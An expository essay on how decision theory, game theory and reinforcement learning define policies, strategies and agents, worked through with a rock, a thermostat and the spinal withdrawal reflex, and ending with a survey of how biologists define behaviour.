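# What counts as a policy or an agent in formal models of agency

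## The question, three test cases and the basic terms

In decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning (the study of how a system can learn to act from rewards), an agent is, roughly, something that acts on its surroundings, and a policy is the rule that determines what it does given the information it has. Researchers usually apply these words to undisputed cases, such as a firm that sets a price or a robot that crosses a room. The definitions differ on simpler cases. When someone steps on a pin, for example, circuits in the spinal cord pull the foot up before the brain can respond. Does this reflex follow a policy? If so, is there an agent, and is it the person, the spinal cord or something else?

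There is still no agreed definition of what counts as an agent. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, an introductory chapter for computer scientists, reports a general consensus that autonomy is central to agency, but little agreement beyond that. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a puzzle they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: what principles could anyone use to decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency?

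### Three test cases

A rock, a thermostat and the withdrawal reflex make good test cases because one line is enough to describe what each does.

The rock stays where it is. Rain falls on it, the air warms up, people walk past, and the output is the same every time. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, have a more pointed version, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its output is as constant as before, but now it has an effect that somebody might want. (A hard enough kick does move a rock, and the one-line rule ignores this. One reason for ignoring it is that the movement comes from the kicker. Abel and colleagues make the same point about a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over: the source of the fall is the ball and its operator.)

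The thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. In Wooldridge's version, the sensor gives one of two signals, "too cold" or "temperature OK", and simple hardware, usually electromechanical, connects each signal to one action. Writers on artificial intelligence call a system with fixed condition-action rules a "simple reflex agent", and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the thermostat as the standard example. The test case leaves out a feature of many real thermostats, which switch off at a slightly higher temperature than they switch on, so that their output depends partly on whether the heating is already running.

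In the withdrawal reflex, receptors in the skin of the foot excite circuits in the spinal cord, which contract the muscles that bend the leg and inhibit those that straighten it (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick 2001, *Flexion Reflex Pathways*). The reflex can be written as the rule "bend the leg if and only if there is a painful stimulus". This is an idealisation, since many reflexes vary with posture and with what the body is doing at the time, as the textbook chapter *Spinal Reflexes* stresses.

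| System | Input | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | anything that happens around it | stay put, for every input |
| Thermostat | room temperature x | heating on if x < 20; heating off if x ≥ 20 |
| Withdrawal reflex | stimulus to the foot | bend the leg if the stimulus is painful; otherwise do not |

### The vocabulary, with the thermostat as the example

An *observation* is what reaches the system at one moment, which is usually much less than the state of the world. Wooldridge shows this with a world that contains only two facts, whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is Prime Minister of the United Kingdom. Those two facts give four possible states. The thermostat senses only temperature, so it has two possible observations and cannot distinguish states that differ only in whether Major is Prime Minister.

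An *action* is whatever the system outputs in response. Here, that means turning the heating on or off. The word implies less than it does in psychology. Lancaster University's *Reflex arc*, a glossary entry, distinguishes reflexes from actions on the basis that a reflex is a stereotyped response without intention. In the formal models, an action need not be intentional or flexible, so calling the lifting of the foot an action does not imply that it is either.

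Observations and actions alternate, and the sequence up to a given moment is the *history*. If a room starts at 18 degrees, a short history might be: 18, on, 19, on, 19, on, 20, off. In the most general case, a policy may use the whole history, but the thermostat's rule uses only the latest reading.

At the second step of that history, the heating was on but the temperature did not rise, perhaps because someone had left a door open. The *environment* is the part of the model that covers such things. It fixes what the system will observe next, given what has happened so far and what the system has just done. Wooldridge represents it as a function from the current state and the action to a set of possible next states. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead use a function that takes the past observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next observation.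 For the room, we might say that when the heating is on, the temperature rises by one degree with probability 0.8 (door shut) and stays the same with probability 0.2 (door open).

The *utility function* introduces preferences, such as wanting a warm room. It assigns numbers to outcomes or histories to represent what is preferred. Orseau and colleagues attach a number between 0 and 1 to the history at each step and add the numbers up. Suppose a step scores 1 if the reading is between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 otherwise. The four readings above then score 0, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 3. Their formula for the value of a policy also gives later steps less weight, multiplying by a discount factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the same history is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.44.

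Decision theorists more often attach utilities to the outcomes of a single choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets such a choice out in three parts: acts, which are the options; states, which are facts outside the chooser's control that affect how things turn out; and outcomes, which are what the chooser ultimately cares about. The *expected utility* of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable it is if A is done:

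EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

The expected-utility calculation in the encyclopedia's example of a walker with an umbrella also works for a room at 19 degrees. The acts are heating on and heating off. The states are door shut (probability 0.8) and door open (probability 0.2). The utilities are invented and allow for the cost of fuel.

| | Door shut (0.8) | Door open (0.2) | Expected utility |
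| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heating on | warm, fuel burned: 10 | cold, fuel burned: 0 | 8 |
| Heating off | cold, fuel saved: 4 | cold, fuel saved: 4 | 4 |

Switching on, which the thermostat's rule prescribes at 19 degrees, has the higher expected utility. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utility of a cold room with the fuel saved rises from 4 to 9, the three outcomes keep their order, with the warm room on top, but switching off now has an expected utility of 9, against 8 for switching on. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the ranking of acts.

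No part of the thermostat does this arithmetic. An engineer might have done it and built the answer into the hardware, or nobody did it and the thermostat's rule simply matches the answer. The formula is the same either way. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary decision theorists treat utility as a measure of preference, so a higher utility for one outcome just means that the agent prefers it. Anyone who writes a utility function for the thermostat therefore has to say whose preferences the numbers describe.

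### Three questions inside the word "agent"

Much of the disagreement over simple cases comes from running together three questions that can have different answers for the same system:

- Is there a mapping from inputs to outputs?
- Did something select that mapping for its effects?
- Does the system itself do the selecting?

Whether there is a mapping depends only on behaviour, not on how the mapping came about. To check for one, a modeller decides what the inputs and outputs are and tabulates them.

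Selection for effects depends on why a system with a given mapping is there. Kenton and colleagues call the rock that fits the pipe "accidentally optimal" for reducing the flow, because it does this perfectly but isn't there for that reason. If a plumber had instead tried several rocks and left this one in place because it stopped the leak, the rock would be the same and so would its mapping, for every input. Only the reason it is in the pipe would differ, and watching the rock would not reveal that difference.

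Whether a system selects its own goals is a separate question. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in the lecture slides *COMP310 Chapter2*, describe the thermostat as having a "delegated goal", to maintain the room temperature, and a delegated goal has to come from someone. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* likewise says that an agent's preferences often come from its designer, but that some agents acquire their own goals at run time.

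Kenton and colleagues use a thought experiment to distinguish the last two questions. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will still send "on" whenever the room is below 20 degrees, and the room will get colder. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a thermostat with a different rule. The mapping is therefore sensitive to its effects if we consider the thermostat together with its designers, but not if we consider the thermostat alone. By contrast, in another of their examples, a firm sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably change its price without anyone redesigning the firm.

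Evolution is the obvious candidate for what selected the spinal reflex, and readers of *Discovering Agents* have publicly disagreed about whether that is enough to make the reflex a policy. The answer depends largely on what "select" means. Engineers compare designs and choose one for a purpose. Natural selection involves no comparison or purpose, but the mappings it leaves behind also exist because of their past effects. A definition of agency that requires selection has to specify whether both processes count.

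### What depends on the answer

Calling something an "agent" in a formal model determines which equations the modeller writes. *Agents Situated in Environments* calls everything in a model that has no preferences or goals "nature", and describes the choice of whether to include something in nature as "a modeling assumption". In its example, it makes sense to model a dog that sniffs out drugs as having goals, but for other purposes a dog can be modelled as part of nature.

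Causal games, the models that Kenton and colleagues use, make the difference exact. A causal game has three types of variable. A chance variable has an equation that fixes how it depends on its causes. A utility variable records how well things have gone for a particular agent. The modeller gives a decision variable no equation, and a decision-maker chooses a rule for it that serves that agent's utility, given the information available.

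Once the heater is altered, the prediction depends on how the thermostat's output is modelled. If the output is a chance variable, its equation is unchanged, so at 19 degrees the output is still "on" and the room cools. If it is a decision variable, with the utilities in the table above and a decision-maker who knows about the alteration, the rule has to be recalculated. Switching on now leads to a cold room and burned fuel whether the door is open or shut, so its expected utility falls from 8 to 0. Switching off still has an expected utility of 4, so the model predicts "off". The two models gave the same predictions while the heater worked normally, so past behaviour could not have distinguished them.

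What counts as an agent matters more when there is a second party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how the interacting choices of economic agents produce outcomes with respect to those agents' preferences. Suppose a tenant who wants more heat than the landlord allows holds a bag of ice against the thermostat's sensor. If the tenant models the thermostat as part of nature, this is an ordinary decision problem in which putting ice on the sensor turns the heating on. If the tenant models it as a player, it has preferences of its own, and the tenant must allow for the possibility that it will stop relying on the sensor. A tenant who uses ice is assuming the first model, but would be wise to use the second for a landlord who reads the gas bill.

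## What a policy is

Researchers in reinforcement learning define a policy as a mapping from information to action. This definition does not include goals, choices or the mechanism that produces the action. Game theorists and decision theorists use related concepts (strategies, decision rules and acts), which differ from policies mainly in the function's inputs and outputs.

### Policies in reinforcement learning

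Let O be the set of possible observations, A the set of actions and H_t the set of possible histories up to step t. In the widest definition, which RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* uses, a policy is a sequence of functions, one for each step. The function for step t assigns a probability distribution over actions to every history in H_t. He and Cevher (2024), in *Lecture 2 Dynamic Programming*, separate narrower types according to what the function depends on:

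| Type | Form | Example for a thermostat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-dependent | π_t : H_t → A | on below 20 degrees, but off for good after ten readings in a row with the heating on and no rise (the boiler has probably failed) |
| Time-dependent ("Markov") | π_t : O → A | on below 20 degrees by day and below 16 at night |
| Memoryless ("stationary") | π : O → A | on below 20 degrees |

Each row is a special case of the row above it, since a function of the whole history can depend on only a small part of it. All the examples are deterministic. A stochastic policy returns a probability for each action instead of a single action. For example, a thermostat might toss a coin at exactly 20 degrees. A deterministic policy is the special case in which, for any input, one action has probability 1.

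A thermostat that reads whole degrees from 0 to 40 has 41 possible observations and two actions, on and off, so it has 2^41 possible deterministic memoryless policies, or about 2.2 trillion. These include "on only below 20", "always on" and "always off".

Whether a rule is memoryless depends on what the modeller counts as the observation. For example, a thermostat might switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Its rule is memoryless if the observation includes both the temperature and whether the heating is running, but not if the observation is the temperature alone.

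A memoryless policy is close to what psychologists call a set of stimulus-response rules, and reinforcement learning researchers make that comparison when they introduce the term. They allow the response to be computed in any way, from a lookup table to a long search through possible futures.

### Strategies in game theory

Game theory grew out of a book in which von Neumann and Morgenstern based a mathematical theory of economic and social organisation on games of strategy. They use "strategy" to mean a complete plan, with a move for every situation in which the player might have to move, given what the player would know at that point. In draughts, a strategy includes a move for every position that could arise on the player's turn. Someone else could therefore play the whole game on the player's behalf without further instructions.

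The plan cannot use facts that the player doesn't have. Game theorists therefore group the positions that a player cannot tell apart when moving, and call each group an information set. A strategy assigns one action to each information set. For the thermostat, "cold room with the door shut" and "cold room with the door open" belong to the same information set, so it must respond to both in the same way.

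Foo and Schipper (2025) explain two ways to add chance to a strategy. A player with a mixed strategy draws a whole strategy at random before the game starts and then sticks to it. A player with a behaviour strategy draws an action at random when she reaches an information set. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) adds that these draws must be independent of one another. A stochastic policy that makes a fresh draw at each step has the form of a behaviour strategy.

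The difference between mixed and behaviour strategies does not matter when players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget anything they once knew, including their own moves. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, one that reaches each point in the game tree with the same probability.

### Decision rules and Savage's acts

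An influence diagram is a graph of the decisions in a problem, the information available at each decision and the things each decision affects. Kenton and colleagues use causal games, a kind of influence diagram in which the arrows into a decision variable show what the decision-maker knows at that point. A decision rule maps this information to an action, with a separate random input if the rule is stochastic. They define a player's policy as the collection of rules for all of that player's decisions. For example, if someone adjusts the heating every morning and every evening, their policy consists of the morning rule and the evening rule.

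A decision rule may have no information to use. In an example from the same paper, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. In the graph, the mouse can't observe where the cheese is. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, against 0.3 for going left, so the best decision rule is the constant "right".

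The statistician Leonard Savage used "act" for something else again, a function from states of the world to outcomes. The table for the 19-degree room in the previous section contains two such acts, one in each row. "Heating on" maps "door shut" to a warm room with fuel burned, and "door open" to a cold room with fuel burned. The chooser doesn't observe the state, and the function does not prescribe a response to it. It records what the choice would lead to in each case. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, keep the two ideas apart: they use "Savage decision theory" for choosing the action with the highest expected utility, and define a policy separately, as a function from a history to the next action. (Whether a chooser should evaluate one action at a time or the whole policy is a further question, on which their versions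 of evidential decision theory divide.)

A policy determines a Savage act once the modeller has specified the environment. The act maps each possible state of the world to the outcome of running the policy in that state. For the rock in the pipe, the policy of staying put gives an act that maps "narrow pipe" to "flow blocked" and "wide pipe" to "water gets past". Different policies can produce the same act. For example, two thermostats that differ only in what they do at 60 degrees lead to the same outcomes in any house that never gets that hot. Savage also allowed acts that no policy could produce, because he counted every function from states to outcomes as an act, including one that gives a warm room with the fuel saved whether the door is open or shut.

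| Term | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-dependent policy | everything observed and done so far | an action, or probabilities over actions |
| Memoryless policy | the current observation | an action, or probabilities over actions |
| Strategy | an information set | an action |
| Mixed strategy | nothing; one draw before play | a whole strategy |
| Behaviour strategy | an information set | probabilities over actions, with independent draws |
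| Decision rule | what is known at one decision | an action, possibly at random |
| Savage act | a state of the world | an outcome |

### When a memoryless policy is the best there is

In the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the best policies can be simple. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ below 1. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. The learner sees the current state.

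RL Theory proves that if the states and actions are finite, some deterministic memoryless policy does at least as well as every other policy, including those that use the whole history. Jamieson gives a strong form of the result, in which a single policy achieves the best possible value from every starting state.

A simple example is a room that is either cold or warm. The numbers are invented. Each warm step adds 10 to the reward, each step of heating subtracts 3, and the discount factor is 0.9.

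| State and action | Reward now | Probability that the room is warm next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cold, heating on | −3 | 0.8 |
| Cold, heating off | 0 | 0 |
| Warm, heating on | 7 | 1 |
| Warm, heating off | 10 | 0.8 |

Suppose the thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Adding up the discounted rewards gives a value of 63.6 for starting cold and 76.6 for starting warm. Now check what happens if the thermostat does the opposite once and then goes back to its rule. Leaving the heating off in a cold room gives 0 + 0.9 × 63.6 = 57.24, which is less than 63.6. Turning it on in a warm room gives 7 + 0.9 × 76.6 = 75.94, which is less than 76.6. So no single departure helps, and this is enough to prove that the rule is optimal. The values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

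v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. With a discount factor below 1 the equation has exactly one solution, the best value that any policy can achieve.

The less obvious part of the proof is that memory brings no advantage. For any policy and starting point, one can calculate how much discounted time the process spends on each combination of state and action. The policy's value is the sum, over all combinations, of this time multiplied by the reward. For any history-dependent policy, one can then build a memoryless policy that chooses each action in a state with the same relative frequency, on discounted average, as the original did there. RL Theory shows that the process spends the same discounted time on each combination under both policies, so their values are equal. The memoryless policy may still be random,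 but in each state at least one action maximises the expression in square brackets, and a policy that always takes such an action is deterministic and optimal from every start.

If there are infinitely many actions, there may be no best policy. For example, if the actions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action a gives a reward of 1 − 1/a, then every action is worse than the next one.

If fuel gets cheaper, so that a step of heating costs 2 instead of 3, the best policy is to leave the heating on in both states, even when the room is already warm. Remembering more or planning further ahead would not improve on this constant output, although an engineer might need to do some planning to find it.

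### Two states that look alike

The theorem assumes that the learner can see the state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) studies problems in which it cannot. The paper's simplest example has two states, two actions and only one observation, so the learner gets no sign of which state it is in. The version below uses the payoffs of +1 and −1 from *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (Williams and Singh).

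| | Action A | Action B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | +1, move to state 2 | −1, stay in state 1 |
| State 2 | −1, stay in state 2 | +1, move to state 1 |

A learner that could see the state would play A in state 1 and B in state 2, and win every time. Because both states produce the same observation, the only deterministic memoryless policies are "always A" and "always B". A learner that starts in state 1 and always plays A wins once, moves to state 2, and loses every step after that.

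Tossing a fair coin at each step does better. The learner then has a one-half chance of being right in either state, so its expected payoff is zero. No other memoryless policy has a higher long-run average. Suppose the learner plays A with probability p. It leaves state 1 with probability p and state 2 with probability 1 − p, so in the long run it is in state 1 a fraction 1 − p of the time and in state 2 a fraction p. The expected payoff is 2p − 1 in state 1 and 1 − 2p in state 2. The long-run average is therefore −(1 − 2p)², which is never positive and is zero only at p = 1/2. Williams and Singh ran a learning algorithm on this problem, starting from p = 0.1 (an average of −0.64), and the learned policy approached p = 1/2.

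Memory is better still. If the learner simply alternates between A and B, it may lose the first step, but it then wins every step. All it has to remember is which action it took last, which is one bit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

| Policy | Total from state 1 | Total from state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | −8 | −10 |
| Fair coin at each step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with A | 10 | 8 |
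| See the state and respond to it | 10 | 10 |

A clock would also work, since "A on odd steps, B on even steps" is a time-dependent policy in He and Cevher's sense. Singh and colleagues nevertheless treat the clock as a form of memory, because the learner has to keep track of time. They also show that the gaps between the policies have no upper limit, because the gaps grow in proportion to R when the payoffs are +R and −R.

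The example shows why Kuhn's theorem needs perfect recall. A player with no memory could use a mixed strategy, tossing a coin once before the start to decide between "always A" and "always B". This loses almost every step. Tossing a coin at each step is a behaviour strategy, and it averages zero. No behaviour strategy can reproduce the single toss. If the probability p of playing A at each step is strictly between 0 and 1, the player will sometimes switch actions, and if p is 0 or 1, she will never use one of them. The result of the single toss affects every later choice, even though the player sees nothing that records it. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994) makes the related general point that when players forget, a strategy can itself contain information beyond what the rules of the game let them know, and that mixed strategies can contain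 a type of information that behaviour strategies cannot.

Williams and Singh also tested a larger problem, a grid of 11 squares in which the learner senses only whether there is a wall immediately to its east or west, and whether it has reached the goal or a penalty square. The best deterministic memoryless policy yielded a reward of 0.024 per step. Their algorithm learned a stochastic memoryless policy that yielded about twice as much, 0.047. A method with memory, from other researchers, had reached 0.12.

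When states are hidden, there may also be no single policy that is best from every state. Singh and colleagues give an example in which choosing action A more often at one observation raises the value of a second observation and lowers the value of a third. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports Michael Littman's result that finding the best memoryless policy in partly hidden environments is NP-hard, which means no known method solves all such problems in a time that stays manageable as they grow.

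### How simple a strategy is

One bit of memory was enough for the two-state problem, and strategies in general can be measured by how much memory they need. In the 1980s, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled players in repeated games as finite automata and measured a strategy's complexity by the number of internal states in its automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states, one of which is the starting state. Each internal state has an output, and a transition rule determines the next internal state from the current one and the latest input.

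His main application was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. "Always defect" needs one internal state, whose output is "defect", and every input leads back to it. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs two internal states, one for each output. If the other player has just cooperated, the machine goes to the "cooperate" state, and otherwise to the "defect" state.

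In Rubinstein's model, players who earn the same from two machines prefer the one with fewer states. This rules out a pair of tit-for-tat players as an equilibrium, because "always cooperate" earns as much against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does and needs only one state.

The number of states a machine needs depends on whether the model lets it read the current input before it responds. Rubinstein's machine produces its output before it receives the other player's current move, so anything it responds to must already be in its internal state. A thermostat built this way needs two states, as tit-for-tat does. If the thermostat can read the current temperature first, it needs only one state to switch at 20 degrees.

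| Rule | States if the output comes first | States if the machine reads the current input first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock; always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Thermostat that switches at 20 degrees | 2 | 1 |
| Withdrawal reflex | 2 | 1 |
| Thermostat that switches on below 19 and off above 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Alternating between A and B | 2 | 2 |

Under the second convention, a deterministic memoryless policy is equivalent to a one-state machine, so the rock is as complex as the reflex. Under the first, only a policy with constant output has one state. Neither convention sets a minimum complexity that a machine needs to have a strategy.

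### Moves that the strategy rules out

Rubinstein also pointed out a puzzle about complete plans. Suppose Ann can stop a game or continue it. If she continues, Bob has the same choice, and if he continues too, Ann chooses again. Suppose her strategy is to stop immediately. It still has to specify what she would do at her second move, which she can reach only by departing from the strategy. If a strategy is a plan, this part seems pointless.

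Rubinstein answers that the strategy includes this part because Ann, to decide whether to stop, has to predict what Bob would do if she continued, and that depends on what he would expect her to do at her second move. The entry for that move describes Bob's expectations of Ann better than it describes her intentions. On this view, a strategy is partly one player's plan and partly other players' beliefs about that player. Other game theorists defend such entries as provisions for mistakes, in case Ann means to stop but accidentally continues.

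The puzzle does not arise for the thermostat. Its rule covers 30 degrees because the hardware would switch the heating off at that temperature, even if the thermostat keeps the room from ever getting that hot. Likewise, the withdrawal reflex normally takes the foot off the pin, but the spinal circuits also determine what happens if the foot lifts and the pin comes with it. These entries describe what the system would do, which does not require a planner. On this reading, completeness is easier to understand for a reflex than for Ann.

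### Reflexes, constant outputs and the process behind them

On the functional definition, the withdrawal reflex has a policy because its rule assigns one action to each of its two possible observations. The rock also has a policy, the constant function "stay put", even if it has no alternative actions, because the definition does not require any. In a worked example from RL Theory, one state has only one available action, and the policy takes it with probability 1.

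Calling a reflex a policy is loose wording, because a policy is a function, which is a mathematical object, and a reflex is a physical process in nerves and muscles. More accurately, the spinal cord implements a policy: for each input, including inputs it never receives, it would produce the output that the policy assigns. A thermostat that has only ever read 18 degrees has the same record as a switch that is stuck at "on", and only their construction makes it true that the thermostat would switch off at 25 and the switch would not. The physical process therefore determines which function a system implements. That does not make the process part of the function, since an electromechanical thermostat and a digital one can implement the same policy.

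A more demanding version of the objection is that a system has a policy only if it in some sense consults one, as the clerk consults the draughts player's instructions. A reflex would then have no policy, because it consults nothing. This requirement fits badly with how the theory uses the word. When RL Theory proves that no policy beats the best memoryless one, it considers every function from histories to probabilities over actions, including functions that no brain or machine has ever computed. The requirement would also mean that the thermostat's rule in the two-state room is not a policy, since the thermostat consults nothing, even though the rule would still be unbeatable.

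The objection is stronger against the term "decision rule". In a causal game, a decision rule has the same mathematical form as the equation for a chance variable, since both take some causes and a random input and return a value. Kenton and colleagues note that once the decision rules are specified, the game becomes an ordinary causal model. Until then, the two differ because a decision-maker is free to choose the decision rule. So calling "bend the leg if the stimulus is painful" a decision rule assumes that somebody or something chooses it, while calling it a policy, in the sense used in reinforcement learning, does not.

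The idea of a policy can also become trivial if a modeller may relabel inputs and outputs after seeing what happened, because almost any process can then be matched to almost any function. A rock has a constant policy if its output is its position, but not if its output is its surface temperature, which rises in the sun. Both descriptions are accurate. To say anything informative about a system's policy, the modeller has to fix the inputs and outputs first.

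None of this makes the rock an agent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that their field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process and its variants, but no standard model of an agent. Kenton and colleagues also distinguish a policy from an agent. In their view, the fixed policy that a reinforcement learner has at the end of training is generally not an agent.

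## Behaviour, action and reflex

A thermostat's policy covers temperatures that the room may never reach, while its behaviour, in the everyday sense, is only what it actually does. Researchers who study behaviour have no agreed definition of it, and reflexes are among their main points of disagreement. Philosophers use "action" more narrowly, usually for things that somebody does intentionally. Whether a reflex is behaviour, an action or neither depends partly on these definitions and partly on what physiologists find when they measure reflexes.

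### Any detectable change

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour most broadly, as any change in an object relative to its surroundings that is detectable from outside. The object's internal structure is irrelevant. On this definition, the rock that stays put has a policy but no behaviour, because nothing about it changes, though it does behave when someone kicks it or the sun warms it.

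The essay acknowledges that "behaviour" is too broad a term to be much use by itself, so it divides behaviour in stages. Each row of the table subdivides the left-hand class of the row above.

| Division | First class | Second class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of energy | active: the object supplies the energy | passive: an object that someone throws; a soaring bird |
| Goal | purposeful: a torpedo that seeks its target | purposeless: a clock; a roulette wheel |
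| Signals from the goal during the movement | feedback: a machine that steers towards a moving light | no feedback: a frog striking at a fly |
| Prediction | predictive: a cat that runs to where the mouse will be | non-predictive: an amoeba that follows whatever attracts it |

The withdrawal reflex is active because, although the pin sets it off, the leg muscles supply the energy that lifts the foot. A soaring bird is passive in this scheme because it controls energy that stays outside it throughout. A thermostat on its own is also passive, because the boiler supplies the energy it controls. It therefore cannot be purposeful, since only active behaviour can be. If we draw the boundary around the thermostat, the boiler and its fuel, the behaviour becomes active.

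Rosenblueth and colleagues define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where the goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. The withdrawal reflex can easily be interpreted as having the goal of getting the foot off the pin, but a falling stone can just as easily be interpreted as trying to reach the ground. They concede that their definition is so vague that it is "operationally largely meaningless".

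They keep the concept of purpose anyway, for two reasons. The first, which the essay calls a physiological fact, is that people who lift a glass of water choose a purpose and the muscle contractions follow automatically. This doesn't help with reflexes, because nobody chooses their purpose. The second is that some machines perform differently from others, whatever their designers wanted. A clock is made for a purpose but doesn't move towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does, and its own mechanism corrects its course. By this standard the thermostat and boiler together are purposeful, because the gap between the reading and 20 degrees controls the heating.

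To classify the withdrawal reflex in the same way, we would need to know whether signals from the foot alter the movement once it is under way. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that a frog's strike at a fly was too fast for this kind of feedback, because the strike would be over before impulses could travel from the retina to the central nervous system and on to the muscles. A movement guided by feedback can still fail. They describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, who try to lift a glass to their lips. The hand swings more and more widely as it approaches the mouth, and the water spills. They compare this to a machine that over-corrects each error and so makes the next one larger.

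### Behaviour without inputs and outputs

Some control theorists define behaviour more abstractly, as the set of all trajectories that a system allows. A trajectory is a record of every variable in the model over time. For the thermostat, the variables might be the temperature and whether the heating is on. The set would then include the sequence "18, on; 19, on; 19, on; 20, off" but exclude any sequence that contains "18, off".

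Like a policy, this set covers cases that may never arise, but it does not label any variable as an input or an output. An electrical resistor shows why someone might leave out these labels. The voltage across it equals the current through it multiplied by a constant. If we connect a battery, it fixes the voltage and the current follows, but we could instead connect a device that fixes the current, and then the voltage follows. The resistor allows the same pairs of voltage and current in both cases, and nothing in the resistor makes one of them the input.

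Sometimes the set of trajectories fits a function in only one direction. If a thermostat reads whole degrees, the temperature determines whether the heating is on, but the heating does not determine the temperature, because "on" is compatible with both 18 and 19 degrees. Wooldridge's simpler thermostat has only two signals. "Too cold" always goes with "on" and "temperature OK" always goes with "off", so the trajectories fit a function from signal to heating and a function from heating to signal equally well. The same is true of the rule "bend the leg if and only if the stimulus is painful", so the trajectories do not rule out that the bending produces the stimulus.

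We know that bending a leg doesn't make a pin appear, because we know something about how the reflex is wired, or because we could bend someone's leg by hand and check. So a policy contains more information than a set of trajectories, since it also specifies which variable responds to which.

### Movement produced from within

Neither definition distinguishes between moving and being moved. Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009), in *Behavioural biologists do not agree on what constitutes behaviour*, asked biologists about a beetle that a strong current sweeps away. The beetle changes its position relative to its surroundings, and someone on the bank could detect the change, but almost none of the biologists thought the beetle was behaving. A natural explanation is that the current moves the beetle. On a third definition, behaviour is movement that something inside the system produces.

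This definition correctly excludes the kicked rock's movement, but "produced from within" is ambiguous. If the trigger must be internal, the withdrawal reflex is not behaviour, because a pin triggers it. But then a driver's braking at a red light would not be behaviour either, and it clearly is. If the energy must be internal, the reflex counts as behaviour, as it does in the 1943 classification. On a third reading, an internal process must turn the trigger into the movement. Spinal circuits do this in the reflex, and a switch does it in the thermostat.

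All three readings also need a boundary around the system. The nerve signals that lift the foot start inside the person but outside the foot, so the movement is produced from within if the system is the person, but not if it is the foot. The spinal cord is a different case, because it produces the signals but does not itself move.

### What researchers count as behaviour

Another approach is to ask people who study behaviour what counts as behaviour. Levitis and colleagues first searched textbooks and papers and found more than 25 definitions that would classify cases differently, as well as over 100 sources that should have defined the term but didn't. They then surveyed three scientific societies, two devoted to animal behaviour and a smaller one to "plant neurobiology". Of the 174 people whose answers they used, 124 described themselves as professionals in behavioural biology.

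Twenty of the survey's 33 questions gave an example, such as "a spider builds a web", and asked whether it was behaviour. The other thirteen were general statements to agree or disagree with, such as "behavior always involves movement". The researchers scored agreement as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and disagreement as 0, then averaged the scores to get an approval rating.

| Example | Approval (%) |
| --- | --- |
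| Geese fly in V formations | 99 |
| A spider builds a web | 97 |
| A person decides not to do anything tomorrow if it rains | 80 |
| Single-celled algae swim towards nutrients | 78 |
| A dog salivates in anticipation of feeding time | 75 |
| A chameleon changes colour in response to sunlight | 57 |
| A plant bends its leaves towards a light | 48 |
| A person's heart beats harder after a nightmare | 34 |
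| A person sweats in response to hot air | 24 |
| A strong current sweeps a beetle away | 5 |

Respondents were not unanimous on any question. For reflexes, the most relevant comparison is between the salivating dog and the sweating person. Their ratings are 51 points apart, even though in both cases glands respond to a cue without any decision. The survey did not collect reasons, but respondents may have given the dog credit for having learned when its food arrives, or seen salivating as the start of eating.

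Only 10% of these biologists agreed with the general statement that in humans anything outside conscious control is not behaviour, so most would not rule out a reflex just because it is involuntary. But 70% agreed that behaviour is something whole individuals do, not their organs or parts, which is a more serious obstacle to counting a reflex that runs through the spinal cord as behaviour.

Levitis and colleagues found that 52% of respondents, including 51% of the professionals, contradicted themselves at least once by accepting both an example and a statement that ruled it out. Of the 24 people who agreed that behaviour always uses muscles, 18 also agreed that a sponge, which has no muscles, is behaving when it pumps water to gather food. With a stricter count, close to 90% of respondents would have contradicted themselves.

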